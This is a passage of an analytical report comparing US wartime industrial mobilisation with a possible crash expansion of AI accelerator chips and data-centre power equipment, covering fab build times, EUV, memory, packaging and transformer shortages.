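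Managers made these changes even though their cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts gave them little financial reason to. They were under pressure to meet delivery schedules with too few workers. The finding is more useful for other emergencies because it doesn't depend on unusually generous rewards for efficiency. But it applies to factories that were moving from hand-building to mass production for the first time. An industry that already uses production lines and runs its machines around the clock may have fewer such improvements left to find.

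### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship, is the other famous example of wartime learning. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,699 built at 16 American yards in four years. Workers built large sections away from the berths where the ships were assembled, so each ship occupied a berth for less time. Output per worker rose rapidly, and economists long treated the rise as a clear case of learning from experience.

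Thompson went back to the yards' records and found two things that earlier studies had left out. The first was that the yards kept adding equipment throughout the program. If a yard installs cranes while it is building its first fifty ships, the fiftieth will take fewer hours than the first even if nobody has learned anything. A study that looks only at hours and the number of ships will attribute the hours saved by the cranes to experience.

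The ships also got worse. Welding was faster than riveting, but some hulls developed cracks serious enough to endanger their crews. Thompson used the likelihood of such fractures to measure quality and found that quality fell as productivity rose. Any hours a yard saved by welding carelessly should not count as a gain in efficiency.

In his first draft, Thompson (1997) attributed virtually all of the gain at Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, to added capital, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of capacity. In the published article, Thompson (2001) concluded more cautiously that allowing for capital changes estimates of learning a good deal, and that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality. Learning estimates from the article that Ilzetzki cites imply that labour per ship still fell by about 14 to 16 percent with each doubling of output, so the yards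 did learn, but less than the simple learning curve suggests.

The same two objections are weaker for aircraft production. Ilzetzki's estimate hardly changes when he allows for investment in equipment. To check quality, he looked at the modification centres, which repaired faults as well as updating aircraft. If plants had saved hours through shoddy work, the centres should have needed more staff as the plants' productivity rose. He found no such link, although he could match only a few centres to a single plant. A Senate investigation found that a subsidiary of Curtiss-Wright had delivered defective engines, but later reports described few similar cases.

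### Did manufacturing as a whole become more productive?

Field calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.40 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Many economists have assumed instead that the productivity gains in aircraft plants and shipyards occurred throughout industry. Robert Gordon, for instance, argued in 2016 that wartime lessons permanently raised American productivity, because people do not forget how to work efficiently.

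Manufacturing output grew by 1.98 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, and hours of labour by 1.94 percent, so output per hour was barely higher in 1948 than in 1941. The stock of buildings and machinery grew by 6.75 percent a year. Field weights labour at 0.7 and capital at 0.3, so combined inputs grew by about 3.38 percent a year, 1.40 percentage points faster than output.

His TFP estimate depends heavily on how he counts capital. In 2018 he counted only privately owned plant, which grew by 3.90 percent a year, and found that TFP fell by just 0.55 percent. Adding government-owned factories accounts for the whole difference. Some of those factories were unsuited to any peacetime product, so including them makes manufacturing in 1948 look less efficient. That is a real loss from the war, but it is different from workers or managers doing their jobs less well. The finding that output per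 hour did not grow for seven years doesn't depend on how capital is counted, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that wartime learning spread across industry.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that manufacturing productivity fell faster during the war, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. He blames the sudden change in what factories made, the loss of imported materials, and the hoarding and stoppages that came with shortages. Field accepts that these wartime figures are less reliable than the comparison of 1941 with 1948. About 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price, so nobody can say with confidence how much they were worth.

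### How both findings can be true

Field uses bombers to show how productivity can rise during every production run and still fall overall. Suppose a factory cuts the labour for a B-24 from 40,000 hours to 10,000. It then stops, replaces its special tools and starts making the larger B-29, which takes 100,000 hours at first and 45,000 by the end. Hours per aircraft fall throughout both runs. But if one B-29 is worth three B-24s, the factory ends up spending 15,000 hours on the equivalent of one B-24, compared with 10,000 before the switch.

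If a B-29 is worth five B-24s, each B-24 equivalent took only 9,000 hours to build, which changes the answer. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, but it could fly farther, carry more and reach Japan. The government was the only buyer and no market set a value on those advantages, so prices do not show how many B-24s a B-29 was worth.

Ilzetzki follows each aircraft model separately, so his study leaves out the cost of switching products. He also compares production lines with one another in the same month, so an aluminium shortage that slowed every plant equally would not show up in his results. Field's totals include both effects. It is quite possible that large orders made a B-24 line more efficient than other lines while frequent product changes and shortages made industry as a whole less efficient.

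The two economists also ask about different periods. Field accepts that plants learned a lot about building particular aircraft, but most of that knowledge was no longer useful once production stopped. Of the 21 American models with wartime runs of more than 5,000, most were out of production by the end of 1945. Transport equipment other than cars, which had reached a fifth of manufacturing in 1944, was back to 2.7 percent in 1948. Meanwhile, carmakers had done no design work on new models for thirty months, and the government had banned the production of television sets just as they were coming onto the market.

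Some benefits seem to have lasted. *Guns and Ice Cream* points out that civilian output rose by about a third in 1946, which would have been impossible unless companies had quickly put wartime plant to other uses. Ilzetzki finds that aircraft plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been short of capacity. Neither finding shows that manufacturing ended up more productive than it would have been without the war. Field assumes that without the war, manufacturing would have kept up the rapid progress of the 1930s, but that progress might have slowed anyway.

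His case against lasting benefits is strongest for products that nobody wanted after 1945. A country that expanded an industry in an emergency and kept making much the same product afterwards could expect to keep more of what it had learned.

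## Can chip production be expanded as tank production was?

The United States had almost no tank industry in 1940, whereas chipmakers already produce AI accelerators by the million and cannot fill all their orders. A government could get more accelerators within about half a year by taking over chipmaking capacity now used for phones and computers. The gain would be modest unless memory production and packaging capacity also grew, and new chip factories would take three to five years. Most of the companies that would do this work are outside the United States.

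### From design to installed server

A crash program to build more accelerators would have to begin with existing designs, because a new one usually takes two or three years. Nvidia and AMD do much of their design work in the United States, as do Google and Amazon, which develop accelerators for their own data centres with help from firms such as Broadcom. Nearly all accelerator designers use design software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from Siemens of Germany.

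The designer sends the finished pattern to a foundry, a company that runs factories, called fabs, to make chips for other firms. The fab prints the pattern, layer by layer, on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It then cuts the wafer into chips, or dies. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips in large numbers. TSMC does so mainly in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in Arizona and Oregon. SMIC of China makes accelerators for Huawei, but it cannot buy the best lithography machines because of export controls, so it gets fewer usable chips from each wafer.

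SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory separately. They thin a dozen or so memory dies, stack them and connect them with vertical wires to form one unit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A base die at the bottom controls the stack. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), some base dies now use the same 3-nanometre process as accelerators and phone chips, so even the memory takes a share of the most advanced wafers. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a generation of technology and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

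A packaging plant then sets the accelerator dies and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring. TSMC calls its method CoWoS. Intel has a rival method called EMIB, and ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of the packaging. Finally, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the packages on boards and build them into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States.

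Server assembly is the only stage an ordinary factory could learn fairly quickly. A maker of telephone equipment could assemble boards and racks, and a car-parts company could press metal frames or make cooling plates. The Detroit Tank Arsenal relied on similar outside suppliers. But more assembly lines would not produce more servers while accelerators are scarce.

### Why ordinary factories cannot make the chips

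A large accelerator die contains roughly a hundred billion transistors, and a speck of dust far too small to see can ruin it. Fabs therefore process wafers in cleanrooms, where fans and filters constantly replace the air, and move them between machines in sealed boxes. They also need extremely pure water, a supply of dangerous gases and floors that damp vibration. A company that turned a car plant into a fab would keep little except the land and the power connection.

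The hardest machines to obtain are those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. A laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in older machines. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that polishes the mirrors. Many American firms made machine tools in 1940, but no other company could copy an EUV machine quickly enough to help in an emergency.

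Older fabs, which make chips for cars and appliances, are better candidates for conversion than car plants because they have cleanrooms and trained staff, but they lack the EUV machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC is closing two of its old fabs and will use the space to support its advanced production, so it is reusing the buildings much more than the equipment.

Even a company with the right machines needs a process recipe, which sets the temperature, timing and chemistry for each step. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, and foundries guard their recipes closely. A designer also has to fit its chip to one foundry's process. C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that changing foundries is not simple.

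A new fab at first produces mostly faulty chips. Engineers call the share that work the yield, and a simple formula describes how it depends on defects:

Share of dies without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

If a new process left one defect for every two square centimetres, about 61 percent of one-square-centimetre phone chips would be free of defects, but only 2 percent of eight-square-centimetre accelerator dies would be. Cutting defects to one for every ten square centimetres would raise those figures to 90 and 45 percent. Designers increase the share of usable dies further by adding spare circuits, so that a die with a small fault can still be sold with the faulty part switched off.

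With experience, Boeing needed less labour to build each bomber, while a chip fab gets more working chips from the same wafers, workers and machines. If the share of chips that work rises from 10 to 70 percent, output grows sevenfold without new equipment. This improvement takes time because a wafer needs three or four months to pass through an advanced fab. Engineers can test some steps separately, but they get only a few chances a year to see how a change affects the finished chip.

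### How long a new fab takes

Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. His July estimate of five to seven years also included developing a new process. An emergency program would do better to build more fabs for a process that already works, which would take three to five years by his April estimate.

TSMC's own projects broadly fit the estimate. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

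| Fab | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4-nanometre | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3-nanometre | Building finished in 2025, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2-nanometre and its successor | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth | Not specified | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date announced |
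| Tainan, Taiwan | 3-nanometre | On schedule in October 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | 3-nanometre | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second | 3-nanometre | In progress | 2028 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) dates TSMC's decision to build in the United States to 2020, so the first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production. The fab used a process that TSMC already ran in Taiwan, much as Packard started with a proven British aircraft engine. Packard reached its planned production rate in a little over two years. But TSMC was not under wartime pressure, and it had to train a workforce in a country where it had never run an advanced fab.

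A finished building is little evidence that a fab can produce chips in volume. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, about two years will pass between the completion of the structure and volume production. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that after construction TSMC still has to install the machines and make the line produce good chips consistently, and that each customer must then test its own design there. Some of the time is spent fitting out the cleanroom, so a shortage of machines like the one that left wartime bomber plants half empty doesn't explain the whole delay.

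Taiwan seems to build fabs faster. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the fab should start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement. TSMC already has a large group of fabs at Tainan, with engineers and suppliers nearby. It may also have prepared the site before announcing the project, in which case the true interval is longer. Announcement dates are unreliable starting points for measuring fab construction, as Roosevelt's 50,000-plane speech was for aircraft production.

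Money would probably shorten these times less than it did in 1940. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities in September. A subsidy would add little to this, but protection against a collapse in orders might help. Wei said that every customer sincerely tells him how many chips it needs, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He therefore discounts the total before deciding how much capacity to add, and sends staff to check that customers' data centres are being built. American toolmakers also feared a collapse in orders in 1940, and held back until the government agreed to buy machines that nobody had yet ordered.

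An outside investor can also pay for the plant, provided that an experienced company runs it. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 investor call, that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei was flexible about the form of the arrangement but insisted that TSMC operate the plant. The wartime government-owned, contractor-operated plants worked in much the same way, but the Army could hire a company with no experience of building tanks, while Terafab's backers have very few companies to choose from.

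### The limits on machines, memory and packaging

ASML's output limits how fast the industry can add advanced fabs. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity to make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into adding another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of ASML's investor call, gives the increase in 2026 as more than 45 percent.

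By October that plan was no longer enough. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects supply to fall short of demand in both years. The company was looking for ways to add more than the second 30 percent.

Growth of 30 percent a year is fast for such a complicated machine but slow by wartime standards, since American output of military aircraft more than tripled in 1941. The comparison is a little unfair to ASML, because an EUV machine prints wafers for many years and each year's deliveries add to the stock, while a bomber delivered in 1942 might be lost in 1943. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines print more wafers an hour. These are valuable because advanced fabs already run day and night, so they cannot add a second shift the way many American factories did in 1942.

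Memory chips are also in short supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do not publish how many HBM stacks they make, so prices and equipment orders are the best public evidence. Statementdog reports that the shortage has raised the prices of both HBM and ordinary computer memory. ASML expected its sales of machines to memory makers to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026, compared with more than 25 percent for processor makers. Both groups need the same EUV machines, so a government that gave accelerator fabs first claim on all of them would delay the memory that accelerators need.

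Advanced packaging was probably the tightest constraint on the supply of finished accelerators in the second half of 2026. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival method because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which implies that some customers would use more wafers if they could get them packaged. t.media reports that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, was growing by about 80 percent a year and that TSMC was trying to triple its capacity. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes some with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing one with 14 times that area. Larger packages take up more of a plant's capacity, so packaging capacity has to grow faster than the number of accelerators.

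Wafers were nearly as scarce. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said their own wafer supply was the main obstacle to AI growth, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that in October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Packaging is likely to catch up sooner, because packaging plants do not need EUV machines and other companies can take on some of the work. If it does, the limit in 2027 and 2028 will be advanced wafers and memory, both of which are limited by the supply of EUV machines.

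### What could curtailment add?

The closest equivalent of the 1942 ban on making cars would be an order to make fewer phone and computer chips so that fabs could make more accelerators. In one respect this would be much easier than converting Detroit's car plants, because phone chips and accelerators often use the same manufacturing process. When they do, a fab can switch between them by changing the masks, the patterned plates that carry each design. It needs few new machines, and its staff already know the process.

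Suppose an accelerator has two dies of 800 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM, roughly like Nvidia's Blackwell. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70 percent are usable, each wafer supplies about 45 dies, enough for 22 accelerators. If one package in ten then fails, about 20 accelerators remain. At those rates, 10,000 wafers a month would yield about 200,000 accelerators a month.

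Those accelerators would need about 1.8 million HBM stacks, including those lost in failed packages. At 12 memory dies per stack, that is more than 21 million dies. If each memory wafer supplies 300 dies that survive stacking, memory makers would have to find about 70,000 wafers a month, or seven for every wafer diverted from phone processors. An order that diverted only phone processors would leave out the memory, which needs most of the wafers.

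Suppose fabs make 800,000 accelerators a month from 40,000 wafers. A government diverts 10,000 wafers a month from phones to accelerators, but memory makers can supply only 10 percent more HBM and packaging plants can handle only 5 percent more work.

| Input | Extra supply each month | Extra accelerators it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Memory | 10 percent | 80,000 |
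| Packaging | 5 percent | 40,000 |

Output rises by 40,000 accelerators, or 5 percent, because every accelerator needs memory and packaging as well as wafers. Only 2,000 of the diverted wafers can be used. The other 8,000, which could have made more than four million phone chips, become dies that sit in storage, much as some wartime shipyards held steel they could not use. If memory and packaging could each grow by 25 percent, the same order would yield all 200,000 additional accelerators.

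The limit on diversion depends on how many suitable wafers phones use. In the third quarter of 2026, according to 张, phones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing 68 percent. The second category covers accelerators, processors for servers and personal computers, and networking chips. If each category's share of wafers matched its share of revenue, moving all the phone work would raise high-performance computing output by about 31 percent. Accelerator output would rise by a larger percentage if accelerators got all those wafers, since they are only part of the category, and a government could take wafers from personal computers as well. But some phone chips use older processes, and AI data centres need many of the server processors, so the limit is uncertain.

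Some of this capacity is in the United States. GeekRadar reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If the average chip is one square centimetre and 90 percent of them work, Apple is using about 14,500 wafers a month there. At 20 accelerators a wafer, the same wafers would yield about 290,000 accelerators a month. These would still need packaging and HBM, most of which comes from Asia. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

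The first extra accelerators would appear after about half a year, since the wafers need three or four months in the fab, followed by packaging, testing and assembly. No other way of adding accelerators is as quick. TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work in Taiwan is also fairly quick, and is the measure most like wartime conversion, because engineers adapt existing equipment to a closely related product.

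Memory would take longer to divert. The lines that make memory for phones and computers can make the dies for HBM, but the makers then have to drill, thin and stack them with equipment that ordinary memory doesn't need. High prices have already pushed the companies in this direction. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers, chiefly those building AI data centres.

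TSMC's accounts suggest that the market has done little to curtail phone chips. The company's phone revenue rose slightly between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Phones' share of revenue fell from 26 to 21 percent because nearly all the growth was in high-performance computing, which rose from about $22 billion to $32 billion. Most of the capacity that a curtailment order could take was therefore still there. Such an order would require TSMC to favour some customers over others, which it told investors in April it does not do when capacity is short.

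### Dependence on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Most of the world's advanced fabs are less safe than American factories were in the Second World War, because they are in Taiwan, which China claims and which is within range of its missiles. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut down the fabs without damaging them. When conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies in the spring of 2026, TSMC reassured investors that the government had secured enough natural gas through at least May and that the company had its own reserves of helium and other gases.

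The wartime precedent for losing Taiwan's fabs is the loss of rubber supplies, when the United States relied on its stockpile and on rationing until its synthetic rubber plants were running. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working, so they would serve as a kind of stockpile. But they wear out and newer designs soon surpass them, and replacing Taiwan's fabs would probably take longer than building the rubber plants did.

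TSMC is moving some of the work to Arizona. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) describes a plan for six to more than ten advanced fabs there, along with packaging plants and a research centre. The company expects a significant share of its 2-nanometre production to be in Arizona eventually. But it intends to keep Taiwan as its main base, and it starts each new process there so that the fab can work closely with the engineers who developed it.

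Intel is the main American alternative. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is selling computer processors made in Oregon partly with the newest type of EUV machine. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates that Intel's most advanced line, in Arizona, will reach at most about 40,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 2-nanometre fabs were due to reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, though some estimates are as high as 140,000. If Intel gave half of the Arizona line to accelerators and matched the yield in the earlier example, it could make 400,000 accelerators a month. Nvidia would first have to redesign its chips for Intel's process, which would probably take more than a year. Intel would have the advantage of doing its own packaging.

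South Korea and the Netherlands are safer from blockade, but their governments have their own interests. SK Hynix and Samsung lead in HBM, and Micron, although American, makes much of its memory in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. ASML builds its EUV machines in the Netherlands with light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, so each country can hold up the other's production. When American buyers competed for steel in 1942, the War Production Board could decide who got it. To get all of next year's EUV machines for an American program, the United States would have to persuade the Dutch government to leave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC's Taiwanese fabs without any, even though the program would need memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

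### Is the delay longer than in 1940?

A completely new chip plant takes three to five years to build, so only the fastest are comparable to Willow Run, the slowest of the famous wartime programs. The chip industry also lacks the idle workers and machines that American industry had in 1940.

Ordinary factories can't be converted to make chips, but that explains less of this difference than it seems to. During the war, American industry relied mainly on new plants and special machinery, rather than converted factories, to make its most complex weapons. The AI industry is also building new plants and special machinery, but its machines take longer to make.

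Chipmaking also starts from a much stronger position than tank and heavy bomber production did in 1940. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, and it has about 20 fabs and packaging plants under construction or planned for the next few years. This growth is concentrated in the newest processes, and 박 notes that the company's total capacity has historically risen by less than 10 percent a year. Still, doubling 2-nanometre capacity in one year would be comparable with the wartime growth in aircraft production, and TSMC expects to do it without any government order.

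December 1941 is therefore a closer match than May 1940, since chip output in 2027 and 2028 will come mostly from fabs that companies are already building or equipping. Private customers have already claimed this capacity, so diverting it would give the government more accelerators without increasing the world's supply of them, except where the wafers came from phones or other products. To raise the total much further, an emergency program would need fabs that nobody has yet planned. Some of ASML's customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, so a government that wanted those fabs by the end of the decade would have to compete with them for lithography machines now.

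## How far does a smaller manufacturing base slow the rest of an AI buildup?

A data centre needs transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment and miles of wiring before its accelerators can run. American factories make much of this equipment, and companies can increase production of most of it faster than they can build chip factories. But large transformers come mostly from abroad and take about two and a half years to arrive after they are ordered, and training an electrician usually takes four or five years. Shortages of transformers and electricians would slow an emergency program more than the general decline of American manufacturing would, and that decline is smaller than the usual figures suggest.

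### Manufacturing in the 1940s and now

Manufacturers employed 31 percent of American nonfarm workers in 1940 and 38 percent in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). By December 2024 their share had fallen to 8.1 percent, as the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Percentage of Nonfarm Workers in America Employed in Jobs Classified as "Manufacturing"* (2025) calculates from official data. But there were more factory workers in October 2026 than in 1940 or 1941. BLS totals imply about 10.1 million in 1940 and 12.1 million in 1941, and the October 2026 figure was 12.7 million, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*, a collection of official statistics.

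Manufacturing output has grown much more than employment. It doubled between 1940 and 1944, and by 2023 it was 11.6 times its 1940 level and 5.8 times its wartime peak, according to the index in FRED's *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders*. The index counts a faster computer as more output, so factories do not make 11.6 times as many machines or tons of steel. Output has also stopped growing. It was about 7 percent lower in 2023 than in 2007, and the monthly index in FRED's *Industrial Production* was slightly lower in August 2026 than in 2017.

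Manufacturing's share of jobs can fall while its output rises, because factory workers become more productive and the rest of the economy grows. Suppose 30 of a country's 100 workers work in factories and make one machine each. Later, 20 of its 200 workers work in factories and make ten machines each. Manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen from 30 percent to 10 percent, but its output has risen from 30 machines to 200.

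The table below adds the other common measures. The figures for China, world output and machine tools are rounded estimates because countries count them in different ways.

| Measure | United States, around the war | United States now | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nonfarm jobs | 31% in 1940, 38% in 1943 | About 8% | Nearly a fifth |
| Factory workers | 10 million in 1940, about 16 million in 1943 | 12.7 million | More than 100 million |
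| Share of GDP | About a quarter in 1947, when the official series begins | 9.7% | About a quarter |
| Volume of output (1940 = 1) | 2.0 in 1944 | 11.6 in 2023 | About 1.6 times American output, in dollars |
| Share of world manufacturing | Just under a third in the late 1930s | About a sixth | Just under 30% |
| Machine tools | One of the two largest producers, with Germany | Less than a tenth of world output | About a third of world output |

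None of these shares measures how fast industry could expand in an emergency. A small manufacturing sector even has one advantage, because it leaves more workers in other jobs to recruit. Factories added about six million workers between 1940 and 1943, equal to 27 percent of the people who had held other nonfarm jobs in 1940. Today, six million would be only about 4 percent of the people in such jobs. But the country had 8.1 million unemployed people in 1940. By NAM's figures, it had 7.0 million in August 2026, with about as many vacancies. A new program would have to hire mostly people who already had jobs, and few of them would have worked in a factory.

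The capacity to make production equipment is a better guide to how fast industry could expand. American machine tool makers raised their yearly output from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, and most of the new arms plants depended on those machines. Today the country buys many of its best machine tools from Japan and Germany. Imports of all kinds of equipment rose from about 60 to about 70 percent of equipment spending after 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026). Net of equipment exports, the share rose from roughly zero in 2010 to 10 percent in 2019 and 30 percent in 2025.

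Silverado's *Assessing U.S. Competitiveness in Durable Goods Manufacturing* finds that American capacity to make durable goods has stagnated, with low investment since 2008. AMT, the machine-tool makers' trade association, argues that American manufacturing is in a golden age of output, investment and productivity. That is a fair description of what existing plants produce, but the number of plants has not been growing.

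The AI boom has changed this in only a few industries. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that nearly all the new capacity is in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about 3 percent of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level, and where AI companies have strained American suppliers, the result has mainly been higher prices and more imports. *U.S. manufacturing's rebound is lopsided* (Brown, 2026) reports a similar split in hiring, with advanced manufacturers adding 56,000 jobs in the year to September and all others losing 16,000.

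China is adding factories, machines and infrastructure much faster than the United States. Singhal, Kortis and Mischke argue in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (2026) that AI has not yet changed investment across the wider American economy. 商傳媒's *鉅額AI投資未帶動生產力 美國製造業面臨高成本挑戰* (2026), a summary of their article, reports that China adds about $4.4 trillion of productive capital a year after depreciation, roughly four times as much as the United States. Building in the United States costs about twice as much as in Asia and can take twice as long, and in an emergency the delay would matter more than the expense.

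### Transformers

Large transformers are the clearest case of a shortage that could hold up finished data centres. Long-distance lines carry power at very high voltage, and a data centre needs transformers to lower it to a level its equipment can use. New power stations need them too. Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, said that without this equipment a company can build a data centre or a power plant but cannot connect it to the grid.

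Estimates of the wait for a transformer differ, partly because they cover different sizes. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a 2025 Wood Mackenzie survey that found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that waits have risen from about six months to more than two years since 2022. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites an estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units. A data centre takes about two years to build, so an owner who ordered the building and a 128-week transformer on the same day would wait about five months for the transformer after the building was finished. Permits and grid queues could add further delays.

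About 80 percent of the largest transformers are imported, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, according to *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (赵颖, 2026). American manufacturers depend on one domestic supplier, Cleveland-Cliffs, for the special magnetic steel in the cores. Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and Dunlop writes that the mills making core steel are already at capacity.

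New transformer factories are coming, but they will take years to open. Hitachi Energy plans to spend $528 million on a plant at Gallman, Mississippi, six miles from one it already runs. Construction was due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). On that schedule, Gallman would take nearly as long to start production as Ford's Willow Run plant took to reach its planned rate. Its largest transformers will handle about 160 megawatts each, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least seven.

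A government could shorten the wait for its own projects by taking transformers that manufacturers are building for other customers. This would be easier than taking wafers from phone makers, because a transformer needs no redesign if its voltage and size are right. But most large transformers are built to order, so many would not fit. It would be better to order a few standard sizes in advance, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with machine tools. Private developers already order power equipment years before a project has a customer.

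Dvorkin expects shortages to raise household electricity bills and cause more power cuts even without government intervention, because utilities have to bid against data-centre developers who will pay extra for speed.

### Would the country run out of copper?

Copper is probably not the real obstacle, although the fullest forecast of these shortages identifies it as the first limit. In that forecast, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) projected how much electrical equipment the United States will need each year to 2030, including replacements for worn-out units. They then calculated how much steel, copper and other material that equipment would contain, and compared it with how much manufacturers could expect to get based on past patterns.

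In the central case, shortages begin in 2027, when the country lacks half of the data-centre transformers it needs and 65 percent of the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that keep servers running when the grid fails. If demand grows faster, even the main grid transformers are 14.5 percent short in 2030, and equipment as a whole is 28.5 percent short.

These numbers are a poor guide to a crash program. When materials run short, the model allocates them first to grid transformers, then to power generation equipment, and last to data centres, electric-car chargers and other users. A government in a hurry to expand AI would probably move data centres up the list. Yao and Dvorkin also used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity, because manufacturers keep their production figures private. Based on their estimates of copper per unit, the data-centre transformers and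 power supplies missing in 2027 would contain about 2,500 tons, while the United States uses more than 1.5 million tons a year. A scheme like the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed copper and steel, could easily free up that much copper, but it could not supply the factories and trained workers needed to turn it into transformers.

Two of their other tests are more useful for planning. If supplies of materials from less dependable trading partners fell by 70 percent, the 2030 shortage under fast growth would rise from 28.5 to 36.2 percent. If running existing transformers closer to their true limits, which vary with the weather, reduced the need for transformers by a tenth, the shortage would instead fall to 22.3 percent. Like adding a second shift at an old factory, this gets more out of existing equipment, and it requires sensors and software rather than a new plant.

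### Turbines, switchgear, cooling and servers

Some data-centre owners avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power, but gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the large ones. By late 2025 GE Vernova, which assembles its largest turbines in South Carolina, was taking reservations for 2029 and 2030. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to supply their power to Microsoft.

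An ordinary metalworking firm could make a turbine's casing or supports, but only a few foundries can cast the heat-resistant blades, and aircraft engines need similar castings. ProEnergy of Missouri avoids part of this problem by rebuilding engines from retired airliners into generators of about 48 megawatts each. This resembles the wartime conversions that adapted an existing product, but the supply of old engines is limited.

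Switchgear, the equipment that switches circuits and cuts off faults, is much better suited to converted factories. Its circuit breakers need specialist makers, but a car-parts company could learn to make its steel cabinets and copper bars. Cooling equipment consists largely of pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and compressors, which the large American air-conditioning industry already makes.

The waits below are approximate and vary with size and supplier.

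| Equipment | Usual wait | American production | What converted factories could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | About 2½ years, sometimes 4 | About a fifth of the units the country needs | Tanks, frames and radiators, but few complete units |
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 5 years | Substantial, with foreign parts | Casings and supports |
| Switchgear | About a year, longer at high voltage | Substantial | Cabinets, copper bars, some assembly |
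| Cooling equipment | Several months to a year | Strong | Most parts and complete units |
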